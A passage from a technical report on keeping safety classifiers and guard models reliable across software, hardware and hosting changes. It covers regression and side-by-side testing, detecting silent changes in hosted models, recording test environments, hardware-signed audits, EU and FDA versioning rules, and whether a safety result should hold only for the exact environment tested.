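Reading only the flips cannot reveal the ones that the judge missed, so Kaya also labelled a random sample of pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. The sample included 25 pairs where the judge had labelled both replies harmful and 25 where it had labelled neither harmful. The human estimate was so uncertain partly because each sampled pair represented many similar pairs that nobody had read, so one missed flip in the sample counted as many in the full set.

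With a scoring classifier or a guard model, the operator can tell for certain whether a verdict has flipped by comparing the old and new verdicts directly. Human review is for finding out whether the new verdicts are better. Reviewers are less likely to favour the new version if they can't see which version produced which verdict.

### Tests in software libraries

Library developers run their own regression tests. According to Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, the tests in Transformers that load real weights compare a few of a model's raw scores with saved values, and the guide's example allows a difference of about 0.0001. Results vary between GPU generations, so a test can store expected outputs for each generation and use the set that best matches the GPU it is running on. An operator with several types of GPU could store a classifier's expected scores in the same way.

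These tests can miss changes that matter to anyone who relies on a particular classifier. Hugging Face runs the tests with real weights every night, but not on each proposed change to the code. The quick tests that run on each change use tiny models with random weights, so they check that the code works but not that a real model's scores have stayed the same. The guide's example input is "Hello, world", which a tokenizer with no character map would still process correctly, so a test with that input wouldn't detect the missing map.

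Developers sometimes switch tests off to let an upgrade through. vLLM's list of problems with the move to Transformers 5 includes about 35 tests and models that the project skips or holds back to older versions. Most fail visibly because a model's own code no longer works with the new library. A few would run but give different results, such as the GTE embedding model, which has an unexplained numerical change. When an engine is reported to have passed its tests, an operator should check whether the tests for a model similar to theirs were switched on.

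Exact comparisons find real faults. In March 2026 a vLLM test failed because a small test model that writes colour codes produced "#f07733" instead of the expected "#f07700". The developers traced this to an incorrect tokenizer configuration file (vLLM, *Base model and LoRA used in test has incorrect tokenizer_config.json*, 2026). Comparing token numbers could have pointed to the tokenizer at once, whereas the wrong colour showed only that something had changed.

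### Side-by-side running and trial releases

Saved inputs become outdated, and a test server rarely has the same load as the production server. Many software teams therefore run a new version alongside the old one before they switch. Both classifiers receive every message, but only the old one's verdict takes effect. The operator can compare the two on current traffic, and no user is harmed if the new version misses a threat. This requires extra computing power to run the second classifier.

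In a trial release, the new version makes the real decisions for a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%. This tests the complete service, including how it handles load and whether users complain. However, each message goes through only one version, so the operator can compare the versions' overall rates but not their verdicts on the same message.

A trial release, in which the two versions see different messages, is much less sensitive than running both on the same messages. Suppose the old version blocks 5.0% of messages and the new one blocks 5.3%. In a trial on 10,000 messages, chance alone moves the blocking rate by up to about 0.4 points either way, so it could explain the difference of 0.3. If both versions run on the same 10,000 messages, the same difference might appear as 40 messages newly blocked and 10 newly allowed. McNemar's formula then gives 18, a value chance would almost never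 produce.

It therefore makes sense to run the versions side by side first and to use the trial release to find problems that appear only in live operation. The trial should use randomly chosen users or messages. If the operator starts with one country or with night-time traffic, a difference in what people write can look like a difference between classifiers.

### Detecting changes in hosted models

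A customer of a hosted service can't run the old version next to the new one, because the supplier has already replaced it. The customer can only repeat saved requests, as Dai and colleagues did, and compare the results. Scores are easy to compare, but chat models used as judges are harder to check because their replies vary even without an update.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two collections of replies to the same prompts. The test counts the positions where the tokens in a pair of replies match. If replies within each collection match noticeably more often than replies from different collections, the two models probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much less able to distinguish a 16-bit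 model from the full-precision original.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later used the same test, partly with harmful requests, on companies that resell access to well-known models. It warns that a pass applies only to the prompts tested and does not certify the service.

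In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use log probabilities for a much cheaper check. They send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times, average the values for each token, and compare the averages with earlier ones. For example, if one token's average moves from -0.50 to -0.58 and another's from -1.20 to -1.08, the mean absolute difference is 0.10. To see whether chance could explain this difference, they pool the old and new replies, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a difference of 0.10 or more, the model has probably changed.

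They compared three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five open chat models. The detection score is the ROC-AUC, and the cost is for hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Many of the changes were tiny, some just a single step of further training, so these scores are consistent with the better results Gao and colleagues reported for larger changes.

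Over more than four months, hourly checks of 189 hosted models found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. The checks found none in the 19 OpenAI models. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a tokenizer update. Two of the suppliers replied that they could not discuss the changes, and two others did not reply, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The method also works only with services that return log probabilities, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned them.

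Near-ties between tokens offer a way round this. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two first tokens are practically tied, so that the model's choice varies even at the lowest sampling temperature. After almost any change to the model, it returns the same one of the two every time. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, a prompt with tied tokens becomes ever more sensitive to small changes, while a prompt with one clearly most likely token becomes useless for detecting them.

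One method for detecting changes in hosted models starts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each as a reference, and later checks need only three answers to each of five prompts. The method reached a detection score of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 at $67 for the best rival that also used only the text of replies. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 hosted models, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

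Neither method identifies the cause of a change or shows whether it affects safety. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, which might not change any verdicts. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it to prompt a closer investigation. For an operator with a hosted judge, that means running the saved replies through the judge again whenever the tracking detects a change.

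### Test suites from model makers

The maker of an open model can publish a test for everyone who hosts it. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 because results varied between hosts, and customers couldn't easily check them (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). The test checks tool calls, the structured commands that a model writes to use other software. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for general use, sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the replies with saved ones from the official service.

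This test exposed the dropped template setting in vLLM. The official service answered 1,286 of 4,000 requests with a valid tool call, while the first attempt on vLLM answered only 218. Fixing the template setting and two other faults raised vLLM's count to about 1,000. Moonshot's faster service scored 1,301, which gives a rough idea of how much two correct deployments can differ.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer suite that also starts with quick checks. It first confirms that the service enforces the required settings, then runs a five-minute test of how well the model reads text in images. Later it runs long mathematics problems, which reveal memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI also gives hosting companies early access to new models so they can find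 faults before customers do.

Neither suite measures safety, so a supplier could pass both even if its copy of the model refused fewer harmful requests. But the method would suit guard models well. A guard model's maker could publish a few thousand messages in many scripts, with their token numbers and official scores. Anyone who hosts the model could then run the first two comparisons without labelling any messages.

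## Recording and freezing the environment of a test

An operator can compare an updated classifier with the old one only if the old one can still run. Months after a test, a written record may be all that remains of its environment. A record such as "Llama Guard on vLLM" is too vague, because it could describe many combinations of files, libraries, settings and chips, which may give different verdicts.

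### What each level fixes

A thorough record has several levels, and each leaves something open:

| Level | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Named model version | Which model the owner or supplier means | The files behind the name and, for a hosted model, everything on the server |
| Hash of the weights and tokenizer files | Every byte of those files | The code that reads them |
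| Locked library versions | The code of each listed package | System software, unlisted packages, the chip |
| Container image | Libraries, system software and any files inside the image | The driver, the chip, start-up settings, anything the container downloads |
| Engine settings | Number format, caching, length limits, penalties | Kernels that the engine chooses for itself |
| Driver | The software between the container and the GPU | The chip and the load |
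| Model and number of chips | The arithmetic units and how many chips share a sum | Which requests share a batch |
| Batch conditions | How many requests run together, and which | Kernel choices at start-up, unless the operator fixes those too |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The operator should hash the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights. The accidental update that Aarsen reversed, for example, would have shown up only in the tokenizer and configuration hashes.

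An instruction to install the library "transformers>=4.50" accepts any later version, so it may install 4.51 one month and 5.3 another. Writing "transformers==4.51.3" fixes the version of that library but not of the packages it depends on. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, but it protects an operator only if nothing else is installed. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the mere presence of an extra package can change the kernel.

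A container image is a saved bundle of software that an operator can start on another machine. People usually refer to an image by a label such as "latest" or "v2", which its owner can move to a new image. A digest, which is a hash of the image, always refers to the same one. Using a digest does not freeze the GPU driver, because the container normally uses the driver of the machine it runs on. It also does not freeze the classifier if the container's start-up script downloads it from a website.

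A record of engine settings should list every value the engine used, including defaults, because defaults can change between versions. It should also include the date if the chat template inserts one, as the template for Llama 3.2 does.

Batch conditions depend on traffic, so no file can freeze them. An operator can record how many requests ran at once during the test, or use batch-invariant kernels so that the batch no longer affects the results.

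The record for a safety classifier also needs to cover its threshold and the code that turns scores into verdicts. These are often part of the operator's own program, so the record should identify that program's version too.

Freezing the live service for years is rarely practical, because old libraries accumulate security flaws. But the operator can keep an archived container on an isolated machine and start it only to score saved messages for comparison with a new version.

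### The same container on another GPU

Pape and colleagues compared serving engines in a single Docker container on an H100 GPU, then repeated part of the comparison on an L40, apparently with the same container. Under Transformers, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.23% of the GSM8K mathematics problems on the H100 and 83.93% on the L40. Each score was the same in all twelve repeated runs, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

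The difference is a net four problems out of 1,319, though more answers than that may have changed. The DeepSeek model's score fell by a net six problems under Transformers but was the same on both GPUs under llama.cpp. The chat models gave long answers, and a guard model's one-word verdicts would probably change less often. Still, a reader could not explain even this small difference from a record that covered only the container.

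### What researchers report

To find out how often researchers describe their environments, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 9,018 papers whose authors had run open text-generating models themselves, and checked random samples by hand at each stage.

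Of these papers, 2,257 gave no link to code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the engine, most often Transformers or vLLM. Readers of the other 64% can't tell which software produced the results, let alone which version.

Another 6,098 papers linked directly to a repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Pape and colleagues found a file specifying the software dependencies in 3,860 of these repositories, or about 63%. Without the 460 repositories that were deleted, empty or held only documentation, the share was about 68%.

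The 68% figure probably overstates how many environments someone could rebuild. The survey counted any dependency file, including one that lists packages without fixing their versions, and such a file does not normally record the driver, the chip or the batch size. Age also makes rebuilding harder. Of the 200 engines Pape and colleagues identified in January 2026, 44 had received no changes to their main code for six months.

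The survey covers language model research in general, not just safety work. It includes papers that use open models as judges but excludes models that do not generate text, such as BERT and DeBERTa. Many small scoring classifiers are of this kind, so the survey gives no figure for how well researchers document them.

### Advice for self-hosted, managed and routed models

What a researcher can record depends on who controls the engine. Pape and colleagues therefore give separate advice for three situations:

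- Researchers who run the model themselves should report the engine and its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings, the handling of the chat template, and any relevant optimizations. Where possible, they should also release a container or a dependency file with fixed versions.
- Researchers who use a managed service should report the supplier, the exact model name, the date, every setting they sent, and any revision or fingerprint that the service returned. They should repeat important tests and treat the results as tied to that date.
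- Some services, called routers, pass each request on to one of several suppliers. Their users should report the router and its version, the routing policy, and the supplier and model that handled each request. They should also report whether the router could retry a failed request or send it elsewhere.

If a router sends half the replies to a 16-bit copy of the judge and half to a 4-bit copy, the labels come from two builds with the same name. Nobody can separate them afterwards without a record of which copy handled each request.

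Pape and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the score for each test item alongside the average, because a classifier's churn can't be calculated from two averages. Their list for self-hosted models omits the driver and the batch size, which a classifier's record should include. They follow much of their own advice in describing the language model that sorted the papers, an AWQ copy of Qwen3-235B running on vLLM 0.13.0 with greedy decoding.

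### What evaluation tools save automatically

People forget to write things down, so automatic logs are more dependable. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used benchmarking program from the research group EleutherAI, attaches its code version, information about the computing environment and tokenizer details to every set of results. A 2024 results file on Hugging Face has fields for the Transformers version, the special tokens, the maximum length, and hashes of the chat template and the test tasks. A change to the template would therefore change its hash, even if nobody had announced it.

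The log is exact only if the names recorded in it are exact. An example in the harness's documentation requests a model with "revision=main", which refers to the files the owner published most recently. Replacing "main" with the identifier of a specific revision would ensure that every run uses the same files. EleutherAI also distributes the engines as separate optional installations, so two people with the same version of the harness may have different versions of vLLM. If the harness sends requests to a remote server, information about the computer running the harness does not describe the one running the model.

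The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an evaluation tool called Inspect. According to AISI's 2024 guide, *Log Viewer*, the tool displays the dataset, test plan, scorer details, evaluation code revision and number of tokens used. The log file also contains the model's name, the time, the generation settings, and every sample with its input and output, according to AISI's description of the format.

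A laboratory can use the saved replies to test an updated judge. For a hosted model, however, the name in the log may not be enough to identify what ran. An example in the UK AISI's current documentation tests "openai/gpt-6-luna", a name with no date. Customers also have no tool that can record the supplier's kernels or chips.

### Rules that mention versions

Two sets of rules already connect an assessment to particular versions of a system, although neither targets safety classifiers for online content.

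The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, a page on its AI Act help site, reproduces the list of what providers must document. Several items concern the environment:

- the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions
- "the versions of relevant software or firmware, and any requirements related to version updates"
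- the hardware on which the system is intended to run
- the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate it
- any changes planned in advance, with the measures that will keep the system compliant
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's lifetime

The list does not mention hashes, number formats or batch conditions, and "relevant software" is open to interpretation, so a provider might list the version of its serving engine but omit a tokenizer package. Annex IV specifies what the provider must write down, but it does not itself state that a new library version invalidates an old test result.

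An amendment of July 2026 kept these items as the minimum. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, provide the information on a simplified form. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

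Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not ordinary moderation of posts or chatbot messages, so most operators of safety classifiers will probably have no duty to produce this documentation. If a classifier is part of a high-risk system, the documentation has to explain how it fits together with the system's other software components. The rules might also cover a guard model in a talking toy, if the model counts as a safety component and the law on toys requires an outside body to assess the product.

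The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to describe changes before they make them. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to medical devices that use AI and go through one of the FDA's three main routes to market (510(k), De Novo and PMA). Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version of the guidance to 18 August 2025 and an earlier one to 4 December 2024.

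A change plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, the modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and the impact assessment covers their benefits and risks. These names come from the earlier version of the guidance, in a copy published by the consultancy Innolitics. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing submission for each one. The guidance makes recommendations and does not require a manufacturer to have a plan. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, proposes a similar policy for medical devices in general.

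An operator could easily write the same kind of plan for a guard model, although the FDA's guidance does not cover that case. The plan might allow minor updates to the serving engine if the token numbers for 10,000 saved messages stay identical and the 90% interval for the net shift lies within 1 percentage point. A switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights would fall outside the plan and require a full new assessment.

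### Results signed by the hardware

Readers of a written record have to trust whoever wrote it. A supplier could test one model and deploy another, by mistake or on purpose, and the record would look the same. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to bind a test result to the files that produced it.

One method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The model's provider sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and data, so neither has to show its files to the other. The environment computes a hash of each, runs the test and produces a signed statement that connects the hashes to the result. The signature depends on a secret key belonging to the hardware's manufacturer and covers measurements of the firmware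 and software image that the environment started from. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.

When users later send a prompt, another sealed environment loads the model, checks its hash against the audited model's hash, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement, so a user could prove afterwards which model had answered. This would prevent a supplier from silently replacing the weights of a hosted judge.

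Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and with a GPU running the 16-bit model:

| | Sealed environment | Ordinary processor | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

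The sealed environment therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor without it. The paper also gives a figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that matches the ordinary processor; by the prices in the table, the sealed environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. In the sealed environment, a judge that wrote 200 tokens about each of 1,000 replies would cost about $12, compared with 24 cents on the GPU. An auditor could easily afford that, but the work would take 30 hours instead of 17 minutes.

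Most of the overhead comes from running the model without a GPU. Some newer GPUs support sealed environments, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but they have not built this version. At the time of the paper, this technology could not spread one model over several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a computation was done as described, are orders of magnitude slower.

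Users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken into sealed environments. Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but would also give an attacker more places to steal the weights from.

For silent changes, the most important limit is how much of the environment the signature covers. Under this design, a provider can audit a 4-bit copy and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. The statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but Kaya's results for 4-bit chat models give reason to doubt this.

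An engine update raises a similar problem. It would change the measurement of the software image, which users can check against a list of trusted images. But if the list includes both the old and updated images, the old test result remains linked to the updated environment, even though nobody has run the test there.

A signed result may not be repeatable either. The prototype chose tokens partly at random. The same 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the sealed environment, 52.6% on the ordinary processor and 48.6% on one with twice as many cores. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these smaller differences to the random sampling. The signature guarantees that one run gave 51.4%, but another run with the same files could give a different score.

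## Should a safety result hold only for the exact environment tested?

A good record shows which environment a laboratory tested, but an operator usually wants to know whether the result still applies after an update. On the strictest view, it doesn't until someone tests the classifier again.

### The case for a strict rule

The argument for this rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety result is evidence about the system that ran, including its tokenizer, libraries, settings and chip as well as its weights.
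2. A change of environment can alter enough verdicts to matter.
3. Checks that cost less than a new test can't reliably show that a particular change was harmless.
4. Therefore, after a change, nobody should rely on the old result until someone has tested the new environment.

In its strongest form, the argument assumes only that nobody can tell beforehand which updates will do harm, not that most will. Kaya found that neither the number of bits nor a general measure of quality predicted which 4-bit chat models would change their refusals, and concluded that people have to compare each copy with its original.

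Kadadekar takes a similar position on batching, where the effects are much smaller. Evaluators often send a model one request at a time and assume that its refusals will be the same on a busy server, which Kadadekar regards as untested. When a deployment choice changes how the model runs, Kadadekar argues, "safety testing should be rerun in that regime rather than assumed invariant". Kadadekar calls this exact-stack validation, which means testing refusals with the batch setting and kernels that will serve real users.

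The conclusion could mean that operators must not run a classifier in an untested environment, or only that they must not describe that environment as tested. Several of the practical objections below apply only to the first reading.

### Generalizing from one environment

An obvious objection to the first premise is that claims about classifiers are meant to generalize. When someone reports that a guard model catches 90% of threats, they mean the figure to apply beyond the GPU and the day of the test. Tests can't include the messages users will send in the future either, but people still apply the results to those messages.

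A laboratory can draw its test messages at random from real traffic and then estimate how far the result might be from the true rate. But if it tests in only one environment, it has a sample of one and can't estimate how much results differ between environments, even if it repeats the test. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got the same mathematics score in all twelve runs under Ollama, but that score was about ten points lower than under Transformers. They advise researchers to report variation between runs separately from differences between engines.

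Applied literally, the rule that a safety result holds only for the exact environment tested is too strict. On a busy server the batch changes from moment to moment and can affect a score, so the exact test environment may never occur again. Even supporters of the rule have to generalize across some range of environments. Kadadekar, for example, asks for tests at the service's batch setting, but not with the same other requests in the batch. It is more defensible to treat a result as evidence about the range of conditions the test sampled, and to require a reason for extending it further.

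A safety result can sometimes be expected to hold beyond the exact environment tested. Kaya ran the original 16-bit versions of two chat models in two programs, MLX and llama.cpp. The rates of harmful or compliant replies differed by 2.5 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other, and chance could explain both differences. This gives some reason to expect results for these two models to carry over between the programs, although a few hundred prompts can't rule out a shift of a few points.

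Results can also fail to generalize for reasons unrelated to the environment. When the models began their own replies, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. When Kaya made every reply begin with "Sure, here is", the difference on the same prompts shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant. A laboratory that retested after every library update but always used one style of prompt could still miss a large change in behaviour.

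### Rare and cancelling flips

One objection to the second premise is that many of the measured label changes are rare or cancel out. Batching changed about 0.16% of chat models' labels by Kadadekar's corrected rate, and Kaya's 8-bit copies changed many labels but hardly changed the overall rates.

Published results are also less precise than they look. If a classifier catches 450 of 500 harmful test messages, its measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 87% to 93%. An update that moves the true rate by 0.2 points doesn't contradict such a result, because the change is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

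A small churn across all traffic can hide a large change in the catch rate, because harmful messages are usually a small part of the traffic. Suppose a classifier receives a million messages, of which 10,000 are harmful, and catches 9,000 of those. A churn of 0.1% means 1,000 flips. In the worst case, every flip is a harmful message that the classifier used to catch, and the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. Rounding would flip some harmless messages too, and in both directions, but a tokenizer fault that affects one group's way of writing could be much more one-sided. An operator can check for this by calculating churn separately among the messages that the old version blocked.

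Whether cancellation helps depends on the claim. Suppose a laboratory reports that a chat model complies with 10% of harmful requests and lists the 40 requests that got through. After an update, the model might refuse 15 of those and comply with 15 that it used to refuse. The 10% figure still holds, but the list is out of date for a developer who uses it to choose which failures to fix. Kadadekar makes the related point about rare flips that an average is a poor standard for requests a model should refuse every time.

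### What a cheap check can prove

The third premise holds for many indirect checks. For example, likelihood and quality scores both failed to reveal changes in chat models' refusals after quantization. But some direct comparisons can prove that a change was harmless, so the premise is wrong about those.

If an update gives a message the same token numbers as before, and the arithmetic has not changed, the network performs the same calculation and produces the same score, so that message needs no further test. An operator could run the old and new tokenizers on a month of traffic. If 12,000 of 10 million messages get different numbers, the update can have changed at most 0.12% of the verdicts on that traffic, and the operator only has to rescore those 12,000.

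The proof holds only if the arithmetic is unchanged, but a tokenizer update often arrives in a library release that changes other code too. The operator can update the tokenizer package alone, or use deterministic settings and compare the scores of a few thousand messages bit for bit. Last month's traffic may also lack characters that appear next month.

If a safety result holds only for the exact environment tested, every update requires a new test. This rule is easier to afford for dedicated classifiers, such as scoring classifiers and guard models, than for chat models. Much of the expense of testing a dedicated classifier comes from paying people to label the test messages. Those labels remain valid after an update because they describe the messages, so repeating the test mainly takes computing time. A chat model writes new replies after an update, and a person or a judge has to label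 them.

Kadadekar does not defend the strict form of the third premise. The paper recommends a light check that compares outputs at the service's batch setting, with ordinary questions as controls. It advises operators to investigate further only if the wording is unstable or refusals flip.

### Security fixes, hosted models and cost

Pinning software versions keeps a safety result valid but means going without security fixes. The owner of the distilgpt2 classifier had to upgrade twice within months to get such fixes, and the scores changed both times. If attackers can exploit a known flaw, leaving it open will often be worse than risking a few flipped verdicts.

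The need to install urgent fixes quickly is a strong argument against banning untested environments, but a weak one against limiting a safety result to the environment tested. An operator can install the fix at once, mark the old result as provisional, and run the saved messages through the updated classifier the same day. Keeping the classifier on a separate machine that only the operator's own servers can reach also makes some flaws in its software less urgent. The operator could instead apply only the fix to the old version, which changes less code than a full upgrade. But someone has to prepare that fix, and the developers of a fast-moving library may not do so for old versions.

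Customers of hosted services can't freeze the model, and often can't tell whether it has changed. Under the strict rule, they could never be sure that a result still held after the test. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help them decide whether to keep using the service. A more practical approach is to date each result, as Pape and colleagues advise, and schedule the next test, which the customer can bring forward if regular probes show a change.

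The time needed for testing is a serious problem for chat models. Reading 2,000 replies at one minute each takes 33 hours. An operator who did this for 52 weekly updates would need about 1,700 hours a year, roughly a full-time job. Installing ordinary updates four times a year reduces this to 133 hours, but each update then contains more changes, so it is harder to find the cause of a shift. An operator with limited resources can test the effects of particular combinations of requests last, as Kadadekar suggests.

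### A dispute over chatbots' election answers

In November 2026, two organizations publicly disagreed about whether a test of one configuration applied to another. The test measured the accuracy of chatbots' answers about elections, not a classifier's outputs.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. For Anthropic's Claude, the figure was one in three.

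Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes a later report on the study by the broadcaster NPR. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through a developer interface (API), so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

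A chatbot that searches the web can find a new voter registration deadline, while one that relies on its training data may give an old one. In Anthropic's tests with questions about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Those figures would not apply to a configuration with search switched off.

A similar dispute took place in 2024. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how journalists and election experts had tested five models through APIs and found many inaccurate answers. Meta and Google responded that they expected their consumer chatbots to better reflect their work on voter information. The journalists then asked four consumer chatbots six of the questions.

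The companies were partly right. Meta's chatbot sent voters to a government website and Google's suggested a web search, and neither gave inaccurate information. ChatGPT and Claude also did better on some questions. Both correctly answered that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate near polling places, a question their API versions had got wrong. But neither sent voters to the election websites that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to recommend.

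The 2024 comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the interface, because the second test took place more than a month after the first and used the free ChatGPT 3.5 instead of GPT-4. To isolate the interface's effect, someone would have to send the same questions to the same model through both routes in the same week and publish both sets of answers. The nonprofit's 2026 comparison may have come close to this, but Bot Mutiny describes it as internal.

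As these disputes show, the strict rule lets a supplier answer any critic by pointing to some difference between the test and the product, because only the supplier knows the full environment of a hosted model. But a supplier that says a bad result from an API test doesn't apply to its website can't consistently cite a good API result as evidence that the website is safe. Since the supplier can run both configurations more easily than anyone else, it seems fair to expect it to show that the difference changed the answers.

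By the time of NPR's report, Anthropic had also updated the default instructions on its website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. Anyone who repeated the web comparison would therefore test a different configuration from the one voters used in October.

### Testing in several environments on purpose

Contrary to the strict rule, some researchers think a good test should deliberately vary the set-up, because they consider a result weak if it appears in only one.

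Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, uses "replication" for repeating an experiment exactly and "reproduction" for reaching the same result in a different way. His example is the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on the movements of Jupiter and its moons. In 1729 Bradley found evidence for a finite speed in the apparent positions of stars, which had nothing to do with Jupiter, and most scientists were convinced. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the other explanations.

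Drummond concludes that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more it can show. He thinks exact replication is at best a way to detect fraud and not worth the effort of collecting everyone's code. He was writing about research papers, and his view goes too far for a classifier in daily use. An operator who can't reproduce the old scores exactly has no firm baseline for measuring the effect of an update.

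Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, take a more moderate view. They support sharing code but warn that it secures at best the first two of three kinds of reproducibility:

- running the original code again gives the same result
- a new implementation gives statistically similar values
- a different experimental set-up supports the same conclusion

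Researchers trained ten designs of image classifier on six datasets, ten times each, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The ranking of the designs changed greatly between trials on a simple dataset of handwritten digits, but was more stable on a harder dataset. Fixing the random seed would have made any one of these rankings repeatable, but it would also have hidden the fact that another seed gave a different winner.

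The variation in this experiment came from training, so its size doesn't indicate how large the effect of a new library or chip would be. The reasoning still applies to environments. A container makes a score easier to repeat, but it doesn't show that the score would be similar outside it.

When Pape and colleagues tested chat models on 198 science questions, Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B by five questions under Transformers and also did better under four of the five serving engines. Under the fifth, LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model was ahead by one question, so a researcher who used only that engine would have judged it the better model. But in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, all five models kept the order they had under Transformers, mostly because the gaps between them were large.

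Whether to test in one exact environment or several depends partly on who needs the result. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners may care most about the particular trained model they will use, whereas scientists are concerned with the general design. Similarly, a researcher who claims that a guard model detects threats well should show that it does so on several engines and chips, but an operator needs to know how well it works on one particular server.

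An average across environments can mislead an operator who uses only one of them. If a guard model catches 91%, 90%, 92%, 91% and 84% of threats in five environments, the average is 89.6%, but an operator using the fifth gets 84%. The low figure may also come from a fault, such as a duplicated start token, that should be fixed rather than averaged with the other results. The maker should therefore publish all five figures with a description of each environment.

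For leaderboards, Pape and colleagues suggest a smaller version of this idea: test each model on a reference implementation and one fast engine, and report the difference. If the makers of guard models did the same, operators could use the spread in scores to decide how much testing to do themselves. If scores differed by less than a point across many engines and chips, a short check would be reasonable on a similar system, but a difference of eight points would mean that every operator needs a full test. Even a narrow spread would not rule out a kind of fault that none of the tested environments had.

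### Matching the test to the change

A rule between these extremes would accept an old result after an update if a check suited to that update supports it. Three kinds of update show how this could work.

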